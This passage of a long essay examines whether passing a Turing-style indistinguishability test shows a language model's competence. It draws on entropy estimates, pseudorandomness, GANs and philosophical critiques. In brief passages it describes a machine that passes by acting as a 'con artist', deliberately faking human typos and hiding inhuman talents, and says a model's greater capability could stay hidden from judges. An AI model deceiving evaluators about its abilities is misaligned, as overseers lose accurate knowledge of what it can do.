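The figure of 13 tokens also depends on the floor of the scaling law being the true entropy of human text, which can't be measured directly. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made the first estimate in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Later researchers had people bet on the next letter, or used computers to predict or compress text. Liu collected the results, which are easiest to compare in bits per character. (The 1955 range below corrects a mix-up between nats and bits in the essay.)

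| Method | Entropy in bits per character |
|---|---|
| People guess the next letter, 1951 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| People guess with more context, 1955 | 0.95 to 1.9 |
| People bet on the next letter, 1978 | at most 1.3 |
| Statistics of three-word sequences, 1992 | at most 1.75 |
| Compression, extrapolated, 2002 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Floor of the Chinchilla scaling law, 2022 | about 0.54 |
| Compression of Wikipedia by a neural network, 2023 | at most 0.86 |

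Most of these estimates are upper limits on the entropy, because a predictor's average loss can't be lower than the entropy but can be much higher. No experiment can rule out that a better predictor would lower the limit further.

At about 4.5 characters per token, a difference of 0.1 bits per character is 0.31 nats per token, more than twice the KL divergence calculated for GPT-4. If the true entropy were 0.1 nats per token below the scaling law's floor, the KL divergence would be 0.24 and the ideal judge would need only about 7 tokens.

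*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed DeepMind's data and found that the company's fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of the original researchers confirmed. The corrected floor is 1.82 nats instead of 1.69, a change almost as large as the 0.14 nats that the calculation is meant to measure. With the corrected formula, the KL divergence at 2 × 10²⁵ operations is about 0.084 nats. An ideal judge then needs about 21 tokens, and 100 times the computing power multiplies that number by about 2.3.

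A correct fitting procedure wouldn't remove the uncertainty. The largest experiments behind the law used models of about 16 billion parameters and datasets of up to 500 billion tokens. Even a model at both limits would take only about 5 × 10²² operations to train, so applying the law to GPT-4 means extrapolating by a factor of about 400. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, using four sets of experiments that included the reconstructed Chinchilla data. At 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

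### Different kinds of text

Human text may not have a single entropy. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a Llama model to measure 925 stories from Reddit and got an average of 2.56 nats per token. Children's stories were more predictable than this, and modern poetry was less predictable. (Different models divide text into tokens differently, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the Chinchilla floor.) A training loss averages over whatever mixture of web text the developers chose, so a model could be very close to human writers on recipes and far from them on scientific papers without its average loss showing the difference.

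Entropy also changes within a text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that characters in web pages became easier to predict as models saw more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Entropy showed no sign of levelling off in web pages, although it seemed to level off in poetry. The evidence per token may therefore also depend on how far into a text the judge has read.

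Barnett and Besiroglu avoid this problem by assuming that language is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics are the same at every point and that one very long text is representative of all the others. They acknowledge that real language is neither. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) does without stationarity for part of the problem. It proves that when a model scores its own long texts, the average loss settles close to the average entropy of its predictions. But a judge has to compare the model's probabilities with human ones, and the proof doesn't cover the human ones.

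### Base models and deployed models

The scaling law describes base models, but most people use models that have been trained further, given instructions, and run with settings that make likely words more likely. All of these change M(x), so the original loss no longer gives the KL divergence. The effect of GPT-4.5's persona suggests that the change can be large.

Even for a base model, the loss gives the average evidence only when the judge is reading human text. When the text comes from the machine, the average is a different KL divergence, with the sources swapped:

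average of ln(M(token) / H(token)) over machine text

Liu assumes that the two are about equal when the machine is close to human, but they can differ greatly. For example, a machine might write exactly as people do except that it never makes a typing error, while people make one in every hundred tokens. A single error would prove that the writer is human, but the judge would have to read about 220 tokens without an error to be 90 per cent sure that the writer is the machine.

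A model may also be easier to detect than you would expect from its loss, especially in a long text. Developers measure the loss by having the model predict each next token of a text that a person wrote. In a test, the model continues its own text, where one odd sentence can lead to another.

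## What a pass against a limited judge guarantees

The ideal judge has unlimited computing power, but nobody who uses a machine's work does. If no feasible calculation can distinguish machine work from human work, it seems the difference can't affect anything people do with the work. Computer scientists have proved a version of this for random numbers. Their proof is the best argument for trusting an indistinguishability test, and it also shows which uses of the work a pass doesn't cover.

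### Pseudorandom numbers

The idea came partly from poker. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali told Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* that they had wanted to let people play it over the telephone without leaking any partial information about the cards, such as a suit. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) published their solution in *Probabilistic Encryption*. Whatever someone can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, they could also efficiently compute without seeing the encrypted form. Someone who lacks the key therefore cannot efficiently tell an encrypted ace from an encrypted two.

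Yao (1982) studied the information that a feasible computation can extract, and supplied the general definition, according to Goldreich's survey *Computational Randomness*. Take two sources of strings that are n bits long, and a test, which is any program that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. The test's advantage is

advantage = |P(output 1 on source A) − P(output 1 on source B)|

A judge who relies on a test is right with probability ½ + ½ × the test's advantage, and the largest advantage any test can have is the total variation distance between the two sources. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and an advantage is negligible if, for every fixed k, it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ as n grows.

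A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If it turns 100 bits into 200, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, fewer than one in 10³⁰. The ideal judge could check whether a string is among them and would almost never be wrong, but an efficient test can't search such a long list. Micali told the magazine that people with limited computing power may fail to distinguish two things that are "very, very different from one another".

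Goldreich's proof that such generators exist assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because recovering the primes from the product seems to be much harder.

### Why a difference in use would be a test

Suppose a program uses coin tosses to check whether numbers are prime, and 1 per cent of its answers are wrong. Someone replaces the coin tosses with pseudorandom bits, and the error rate rises to 5 per cent. It would then be possible to build a test for pseudorandom strings:

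1. Take a string of unknown origin.
2. Run the program on a number whose status is known, with the string in place of coin tosses.
3. Output 1 if the answer is wrong.

This test outputs 1 for 5 per cent of pseudorandom strings and 1 per cent of random ones, so its advantage is 0.04. It is efficient, because the program is. But no efficient test can have an advantage that large, so the error rate can't have risen to 5 per cent. The argument doesn't depend on what the program does, so it covers every efficient program, including ones not yet written. But it covers only consequences that someone could check efficiently, because step 3 requires such a check.

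Repeated use weakens the guarantee. Suppose no judge in a given class has an advantage above ε on a single text, and a company replaces 50 human texts with machine texts, one at a time. Each replacement can change the probability of any outcome by at most ε. If a replacement had a larger effect, a judge could put a text of unknown origin in that position, fill the other 49 with texts of known origin, and use the outcome to guess the unknown text's origin with an advantage above ε. The total change is therefore at most 50ε. For pseudorandom numbers this is still negligible. But if the best judge is right 51 per cent of the time, ε is 0.02 and 50ε is 1, which is no guarantee because a probability can never change by more than 1.

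### Which uses a pass covers

The same argument works for any class of judges. If no judge in the class has an advantage above ε, machine and human work are interchangeable, to within ε, in every use that a judge in the class could carry out and check. There is no guarantee for any other use. Goldreich makes this point about early random-number generators, which engineers assessed with statistical tests. A sequence that passed those tests might still fail a new one, and so might not be good enough for a new application.

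Cryptographers prove their results for every judge in a class, including judges nobody has thought of, but an experiment covers only the judges who took part. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers failed to recognise machine-written articles, but five experienced readers recognised nearly all of them, so the first group's failure guaranteed nothing about human readers in general.

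A company might buy programs for calculating with dates and have a reviewer read them without running them. If no reviewer who only reads the programs can tell the machine's from those of human programmers, the company can use either for purposes that depend only on reading, such as teaching people how to lay out code. But it hasn't learned whether the programs work. If 5 per cent of the human programs crash and 20 per cent of the machine's do, anyone who runs a program once has a test with an advantage of 0.15.

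Another reviewer runs each program on 100 random dates. A pass against every reviewer of this kind means that the machine's programs crash on ordinary dates about as often as human ones, which also crash sometimes. But the machine's programs might all fail on 29 February, a date that a sample of 100 includes only about 7 per cent of the time. A payroll office that used one of them every day would usually encounter the failure within four years.

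*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also ranks judges by what they can examine. In its example, a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's probability of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files and outcomes, and must decide whether the outcomes are real or were drawn at random using the program's probabilities. A board with the least access sees nothing else. With increasing access, it can also see the program's predictions for those patients, request predictions for any other patient, or read the program's code.

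A program can be fairly simple and still pass if judges can't ask it extra questions or read its code. Its size needs to grow only in proportion to the size of the judges and to 1/ε². If judges can question it or read its code, the required size can grow much faster, and Dwork and colleagues show that this is unavoidable under plausible assumptions. They conclude that auditors should be able to question such programs, rather than only receive their past predictions.

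A program can pass against every efficient judge and still have little predictive power. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no feasible analysis of their files can separate the groups. A program that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance passes. Dwork and colleagues call this prediction the best computationally feasible understanding of the case. That is reasonable until someone invents a blood test that separates the groups. The class of efficient judges doesn't include such a test, because its result isn't in the files.

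### From random numbers to intelligence

Cryptographers have extended the result to judges who ask questions. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali build functions that no efficient judge can tell from random ones, even when the judge chooses the inputs. Goldreich compares this with Turing's test, since both treat a judge's failure to find a difference as proof that the difference doesn't matter to how the thing functions. But he ends his survey by saying this approach is as unjustified for "thinking beings" as it is justified for computing devices.

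*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) uses indistinguishability to compare intelligence. It proposes that an AI system A is at least as intelligent as a system B if B can't tell A's imitation of B from another copy of B. A can then do everything B can do, "at least from B's perspective". That qualification matters because if B never runs code, A could pass with programs that don't work.

Mitropolsky wants to use this definition to rank systems, which requires that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This doesn't follow automatically, because B judged A and C judged B, and C might detect a difference that B missed. He sketches a proof only for a modified test and a special class of systems, which must, among other things, be willing to ask each other for imitations.

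In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) draw a more cautious conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that any claim about a model's capability should state which evaluators the model has passed and what resources those evaluators had, and that developers who spend more on a model should spend more on evaluating it. They acknowledge that real uses may fall outside the chosen class of evaluators, so a pass can't replace a separate assessment before deployment.

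### Judges who miss a lack of variety

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) show what can happen when the judge is too weak. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures, for example, from real ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that make this harder. With an ideal discriminator, training would settle only when the generated and real pictures had identical distributions. In practice, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains, the discriminator is a network of limited size trained on a limited number of pictures.

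Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that training may appear successful even though the generator's distribution is far from the real one. A simple version of the problem involves a generator that only repeats m real pictures, chosen at random. Each of N judges looks at one picture and accepts or rejects it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given judge's acceptance rate on the m pictures differs by more than ε from its rate on all real pictures is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Some set of m pictures will therefore satisfy every judge at once if

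2N × e^(−2mε²) < 1, which means m > ln(2N) / (2ε²)

With an ε of 0.01, about 73,000 pictures are enough for the generator to pass a million judges, and 107,000 are enough for a billion, however varied real pictures are. The generator can leave out everything else, including whatever is rare and valuable. A bigger discriminator helps only slowly, because the number of pictures the generator needs grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's number of parameters.

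In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) explain that the set of discriminators has to be large enough to identify the true distribution, yet small enough that success on the training pictures carries over to new ones. They prove that even single-neuron networks can identify the distribution, if none of the possible networks of this kind finds any difference. The generator that repeats 107,000 pictures doesn't contradict this, because it can pass when its judges find a small difference.

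A judge who sees many pictures at once can catch this generator by looking for repeats. The batch can be fairly small because of the birthday paradox, by which a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. If a generator has K equally likely pictures, a batch of about 1.18 × √K has an even chance of containing a duplicate, which is about 385 pictures when K is 107,000. *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) used this test on well-known GANs and found duplicates suggesting that their variety was fairly low. The test gives only a rough estimate of variety, since a single overused picture can also produce duplicates.

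People who judge one text at a time have the same weakness. A chatbot that answers every message with "That sounds fun, tell me more!" may seem human in each exchange, but anyone who read a hundred of its replies together could tell that they didn't come from a hundred different people. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduced a measure called HUSE to detect this lack of variety. For each text, HUSE combines people's ratings of how typical it seems with the probability that the model gives it. The ratings stand in for the unknown probability that a person would write the text, so the two numbers approximate what the ideal judge would compare.

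A simple classifier uses these numbers to separate human from machine texts, and HUSE is twice its error rate. A score of 1 means the classifier can only guess, and 0 means it makes no mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues tested systems that wrote summaries and casual conversation. When they changed the settings to favour likely words, people rated the texts higher, but HUSE fell because the texts had become less varied. That loss of variety would matter to a company that needs a hundred different slogans, though perhaps not to one that needs a single slogan.

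### Next-token prediction and limited judges

Base models learn to predict the next token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that this training can produce text that limited judges can't tell from the training text, even though it doesn't aim to fool them. The judges see the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. Both the model and the judges are recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a limited working memory.

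The proof uses a successful judge to build a better model. Suppose a judge flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, with an advantage of α. One could multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−α), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Doing this for suitably spaced stretches of text lowers the training loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. The new model is only slightly larger because it adds only the judge and some working memory.

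If training a slightly larger model lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k), no judge of the chosen size can have an advantage above ε over the smaller model. Developers don't need to find a judge, or even know whether one exists. The loss can't fall forever, so it can drop by this much at only a limited number of sizes. If developers choose the first size at random from a wide enough range, they have at least a 90 per cent chance of avoiding those sizes.

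For judges who read 100 tokens and are right at most 55 per cent of the time, ε is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token. Guaranteeing the same result against the ideal judge through Pinsker's inequality would require a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per token, about 700 times smaller than Liu's estimate for GPT-4. Under Cao and Vempala's theorem, the distributions may still differ greatly, as long as no small judge can use the difference.

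This can amount to a guarantee of competence. If the training text consists of correct derivations, and a small network could check them, a model that meets the conditions must also produce correct derivations nearly all the time. But there is no reason to think that today's language models meet all the conditions:

- The theorem concerns recurrent networks, whereas most current language models are transformers, a different design.
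- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a model of a given size and running time. The usual training methods don't guarantee this.
- It uses the average loss over all possible training documents, and leaves open how many documents developers would need.
- The model's size stays within reasonable bounds, but its running time may grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. A small judge can check the prime factors of a number by multiplying them, but finding those factors may take the model an enormous amount of time.

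The theorem also does not cover a judge who reads more than k tokens of the model's writing, or a model that has been further trained to follow instructions. Because the comparison is with the training text, a model trained on mediocre code would pass by writing mediocre code.

### A test that a copying machine passes

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) groups all possible inputs so that two belong to the same group if the judge can't tell them apart. This grouping is the judge's partition, and the system under test has one too. If the system can't distinguish two questions, it must answer both the same way, so it will get at least one wrong if no answer is acceptable for both.

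In Mahran's echo test, the judge sends a message and accepts any reply that looks the same as the message. To pass every time, a system must draw every distinction that the judge draws. Mahran proves that no other test this judge can grade reveals more about which distinctions a system can draw. But a program that just copies its input passes without being competent at anything. To measure competence, the judge could instead ask for a paraphrase or the solution to a problem.

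Mahran illustrates the judge's limits with worked solutions that have valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. There are 20 combinations, but a judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish only 10, and can't tell a system that follows the reasoning from one that ignores it. With a second judge who reads only the reasoning, the two together could distinguish all 20. Adding another judge who reads only final answers would not help, however many problems they marked.

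The theory assumes that a system always gives the same reply to the same input, keeps no memory between questions, and either fully distinguishes two inputs or doesn't distinguish them at all. Language models don't fit these assumptions well because they usually choose tokens at random, use earlier messages, and may distinguish two inputs only some of the time. The theory's full guarantee also requires the judge to try every input.

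Mahran accounts for part of the randomness. A system that can't tell two messages apart and chooses its replies at random has at most a one in four chance of passing the echo test on both, and repeating the questions lowers that chance further. But a language model that can copy its prompt already counts as distinguishing all prompts, so its wrong answers are failures of competence, which the theory isn't meant to measure.

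## Whether indistinguishable output shows competence

Barnett and Besiroglu hold that indistinguishability implies competence. The argument is that if a machine did a task worse than people do, a judge could use its mistakes to tell its work from theirs. So if no judge can identify the machine, it must do the task at least as well as people do.

Shieber (2004) compares inferring competence from indistinguishable output to measuring length. If nobody can find a difference in length between a rod and a standard metre, the rod is a metre long. But someone whose ruler shows only whole centimetres can't tell a rod of 100 centimetres from one of 100.2.

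The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Barnett and Besiroglu cite, applied the argument to minds. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), he held that we can infer a mind only from indistinguishable performance, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts. He wrote elsewhere that we believe other people have minds because they are indistinguishable from us in all the relevant respects.

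Competence should be easier to infer than a mind, because it is a matter of what someone can do. Shieber contrasts having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A child can fake a cold, because a real cold has a hidden cause. But with fluency, "the symptoms are the fluency", so it makes no sense to say that a man who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only faking it.

### What the argument requires

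The argument works only if a judge could have found the difference. Suppose a machine writes prescriptions, and we want to know whether it does so as well as doctors. We would need:

- a judge who can recognise the mistakes that matter, such as a dangerous dose;
- enough output, since a judge who checks 300 prescriptions has only a 26 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in a thousand;
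- cases that cover the whole task, because routine prescriptions won't show how the machine handles two drugs that rarely occur together.

Harnad thought that typed conversation covers too little, because people also act in the physical world. He proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to match everything people can do. A narrower test is enough if the claim about the machine is also narrow. A machine that passes a written test may be able to prescribe drugs, but the test doesn't show whether it can give an injection. According to Shieber, Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that intelligence also requires flexible behaviour. Coverage matters here too, because a judge can test for flexibility only by asking varied questions.

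Shieber uses a dartboard to explain how answers to some questions can be evidence about questions nobody asked. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random land in the red part of the board, that part almost certainly covers more than half of it. Now suppose a machine would respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in three quarters or more of k randomly chosen conversations is less than

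e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 140 million for 300. (Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion for 300, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

Real judges don't choose their questions at random. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, so passing their test is mainly evidence of skill at small talk. A fixed list of difficult questions has a different weakness. A commenter on *The flawed Turing test* points out that a designer can anticipate a decisive question and prepare an answer to it.

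Even a random sample can miss rare kinds of questions, such as questions about drug doses, so a judge would need to sample those separately.

Shieber adds that a transcript is weaker evidence for its readers than the conversation was for the judge. They can't know whether the judge chose the questions freely or kept to topics the machine was prepared for. The judge also has to be sure that the machine works alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by relaying messages between the two judges, so that each is talking to a person.

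### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that has no intelligence but responds sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour and keep those in which one side always responds sensibly. That side's replies could imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line.

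The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every clever reply. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

Block accepts that the list would be absurdly long. He supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. But he argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute it.

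Shieber grants the logical point, but argues that no real machine could pass in this way. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. A judge who types n bits of text could therefore have typed about 2ⁿ different things, and the machine needs an entry for each. Twenty more words add 100 bits and make the table about 10³⁰ times as large. A store of S bits can cover only about log₂ S bits of conversation. At Shieber's speaking rate of 200 words per minute, this gives:

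| Storage | Bits stored | Longest conversation covered | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 9 words | 3 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 19 words | 6 seconds |
| The universe, by a limit from quantum gravity | 10¹²⁰ | 80 words | 24 seconds |
| The universe, by a more generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | 133 words | 40 seconds |
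| A store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger still | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 797 words | 4 minutes |

The generous estimate assumes that every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres wide can hold a bit. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the speed of light, since a table as large as the universe would take billions of years to send some of its answers. If a signal has to cross the table during the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds, even at the same impossible density.

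These numbers matter only because the judge could have asked anything. After a pass, we have seen the machine reply only to the questions the judge asked, and a small table could hold those replies. But if the judge chose the questions unpredictably, the machine would probably have replied sensibly to most others too, and a table with that many replies could not exist. A machine that does well in many varied five-minute conversations must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

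There are still many ways to pass the test without much intelligence. Block suggests combining a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's, because real people also misread questions, wander off the subject and complain about the test. Shieber claims only to have answered the objection based on memorising machines, and leaves open whether another argument against the test succeeds.

### Understanding and capability

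Block also imagines a computer that calculates the motion of every particle in someone's body and types whatever that person would have typed. A longer conversation wouldn't require a larger machine, so Shieber's calculation doesn't rule this one out. Block doubts that it would be intelligent either. But if it simulated a good lawyer, its legal advice would be as good as the lawyer's.

The same distinction answers John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, producing replies as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Harnad also thinks that manipulating symbols is not enough for a mind, which is one reason he wants the test to involve a robot.

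The Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room's replies are good, whether or not the room understands Chinese. Someone who asks it to explain a Chinese contract gets a correct explanation. A lack of understanding would reduce the room's capability only if it made some replies worse, and a judge might then notice.

### Credulous judges and a vague target

Block thought that human judges might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style, or accept a mindless one because they are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, was once asked by his secretary to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

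Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, object to the test's design. A pass means the judge found no difference, and psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding nothing, because it's always possible that someone who looked harder would have found something. In Turing's original game, for example, a judge who had read sociolinguistic research might ask both players to describe colours, because some studies found that American women used a wider range of colour words than men. The next study might provide another clue, so the game has no fixed standard of success.

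Including controls such as ELIZA, stating a margin and using better judges partly address this objection, but only for the kind of judge that took part.

Hayes and Ford also say that it's unclear what the test measures. If it measures "human conversational competence", and nobody can define that except as the ability to pass, the test is circular. If a judge must always call one of two players a machine, some people will fail too. In the Loebner Prize contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs full of information.

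Competence at small talk is hard to define independently of the judges' opinions, because hardly any answer counts as wrong. It is much easier to define for tasks that have their own standard of correctness. A program runs or crashes whatever the judge thinks of it, and a bilingual reader can check whether a translation has left out a sentence. For such tasks, indistinguishable output is evidence of competence only if the judges were able to detect incompetence. In practice they often aren't, since many rely on writing style.

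### Questions only a human could answer

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but objects that hardly anything except a human could pass it. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there agree to certify that a machine can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jet aircraft and bats would all fail this test.

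French thinks a questioner could expose any machine that hadn't lived a human life, however intelligent it was. People have countless unconscious associations between words, sounds and experiences. The questioner might ask the players to rate, from 0 to 10, how well "Flugblogs" would work as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. The players might also rate dry leaves as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. Before the test, the questioner puts 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people. According to French, the player whose ratings come closer to the group's average is almost certainly the human.

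His rule has a flaw, because individual people differ from the average. If a typical person's ratings are 2 points from the average, a machine whose ratings are always 1 point from it will win. The rule therefore rewards predicting typical answers, which a model without a body can learn to do from human writing. A simple program later gave suitable answers to some of French's sample questions using word statistics from about 350 million web pages. A better judge would also measure how widely people's ratings vary, and would be suspicious of a player whose ratings were always close to the average.

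*Peeking behind the screen* goes further and argues that only a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy" of a person could pass the standard test. Language models have since passed short versions of it, though they are not such copies. But none of the judges in those tests had polled a group of people in advance, so French may still be right about more demanding tests.

Questions such as what to call a teddy bear may make a test much harder for a machine without making it a better test of a particular job. A pass would be no less convincing, but a machine could fail these questions and still be excellent at tax law.

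### Why imitation can be harder than the task

A machine that passes as a doctor needs medical knowledge, but it also has to imitate the gaps in a doctor's knowledge. If it can recall the dose of every drug, it must work out which ones a doctor would have to look up, and then pretend to look them up. It must also occasionally make the kinds of mistakes a doctor would make.

Hayes and Ford therefore call the machine that would win the game "an artificial con artist". It would have to keep track of the impression it is making and hide any inhuman talents. They mention a Loebner Prize winner that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. They compare such tricks to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

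A competent machine may fail the test because passing takes the extra work of imitating human habits and mistakes. This also explains why the instruction-tuned models that people find most useful can be easier to detect than base models. The extra work doesn't make every pass more impressive, because skill at making plausible typing errors is no evidence of skill at medicine.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author can pick 43 and 47, multiply them and write "2021, 43, 47". A model that has read only "2021" has to factor it to predict the rest. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring their product is not.

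People make mistakes without trying, but a model needs enough information about the writer to predict where they will occur. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone else's errors. She may guess them correctly without making as many herself.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human", which drew objections. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the comparison a type error, arguing that human brains also predict what their senses will report and that perfect prediction would be about equally hard in both cases. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to learn abilities that people lack. His examples are convincing on that point because they show that training can keep rewarding improvement beyond human ability, though they don't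 show that any particular model will improve that far.

Producing text that a person might have written is usually easier than predicting what a particular person did write. For example, a machine can pass as a person who lists large numbers with their prime factors by choosing its own primes and multiplying them, even if it could not factor the numbers in someone else's list. If a judge gave it a 600-digit product and asked for the factors, a correct answer would give it away, because no person could find them unaided. The machine may also be more capable than the character it plays, and the judge would not find out.

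Yudkowsky's argument applies most directly to base models, since developers also train most other models on human feedback, as *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* mentions.

### Better at prediction, worse at writing

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested people on next-token prediction, the task on which developers train base models. Sixty participants guessed each token in random passages from web pages before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses, with an average accuracy of 29 per cent. GPT-3 reached 56 per cent on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were right between 26 and 32 per cent of the time.

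People can't give a probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, as a model does, so in a second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one suggested by a small version of GPT-2. The participants chose a probability for each token from a list. The researchers used the ratios of these probabilities to estimate a person's training loss, which was worse than that of small GPT-2 models.

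The size of the gap is uncertain. Tokens are often fragments of words, which are awkward for people to guess, and the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In the second experiment, some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at stating probabilities would look like bad predictors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have an advantage because they store more general knowledge than people do.

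These models were still worse than people at much else. GPT-2, for example, predicted text better than people but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to consider all of them. After "She ordered a", the next word might be "coffee", "taxi" or "replacement". Always choosing "coffee" would produce sensible text but poor predictions.

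*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* also warns that a model may predict well but plan poorly. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post described how ChatGPT wrote about chess games in 2023. It might say that a queen had been captured when it hadn't, then continue as if it had. Each sentence could look like one from a chess book, but the analysis as a whole was useless.

A person who wrote by sampling from the probabilities in the second experiment would presumably produce worse text than GPT-2 did, yet people write human text without difficulty, so their writing skill doesn't come from being good at this prediction game. Training loss is a useful measure of how closely a model predicts human text, but it doesn't show whether the model can write a sound chess analysis. A judge has to read a whole analysis to determine that.

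### Where the inference holds

The inference is sound in a limited form. Suppose that people make a serious mistake in a proportion h of cases, that the judges can recognise such mistakes, and that none of them has an advantage above ε. By the interchangeability argument, the machine then makes serious mistakes in at most a proportion h + ε of the same kind of cases. This bound holds whether or not the machine thinks or understands.

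How much indistinguishability shows about competence depends on how often people make mistakes. If ε is 0.02, the best judge is right 51 per cent of the time, and the machine's error rate can exceed the human rate by at most 2 percentage points. If human translators seriously mistranslate 10 per cent of difficult sentences, the machine mistranslates at most 12 per cent, which many customers would accept. If pharmacists make a dangerous mistake in 0.1 per cent of prescriptions, the machine's rate could be as high as 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times the pharmacists' rate. Statisticians would need about 18,500 prescriptions from each source to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubled rate, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, so a judge can't establish that the machine is as safe as a pharmacist by chatting with it for an afternoon.

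Passing an indistinguishability test is good evidence of competence at work that people do often and imperfectly, and that a qualified judge can check from the result, such as translation, bookkeeping or short programs with thorough tests. It's weak evidence where mistakes are rare and serious, or where they appear only years later. In open-ended conversation, passing shows that the machine can converse like a person, but there may be no further skill to infer.

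In the most favourable cases, though, blind grading, as with the legal memos, would measure competence more directly. Asking the judge to identify the machine is still useful when nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong. A marking scheme for translations might cover accuracy and grammar but not tone. A judge looking for any difference might notice that the machine had made an apology sound sarcastic.

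## Turning indistinguishability into a forecast of transformative AI

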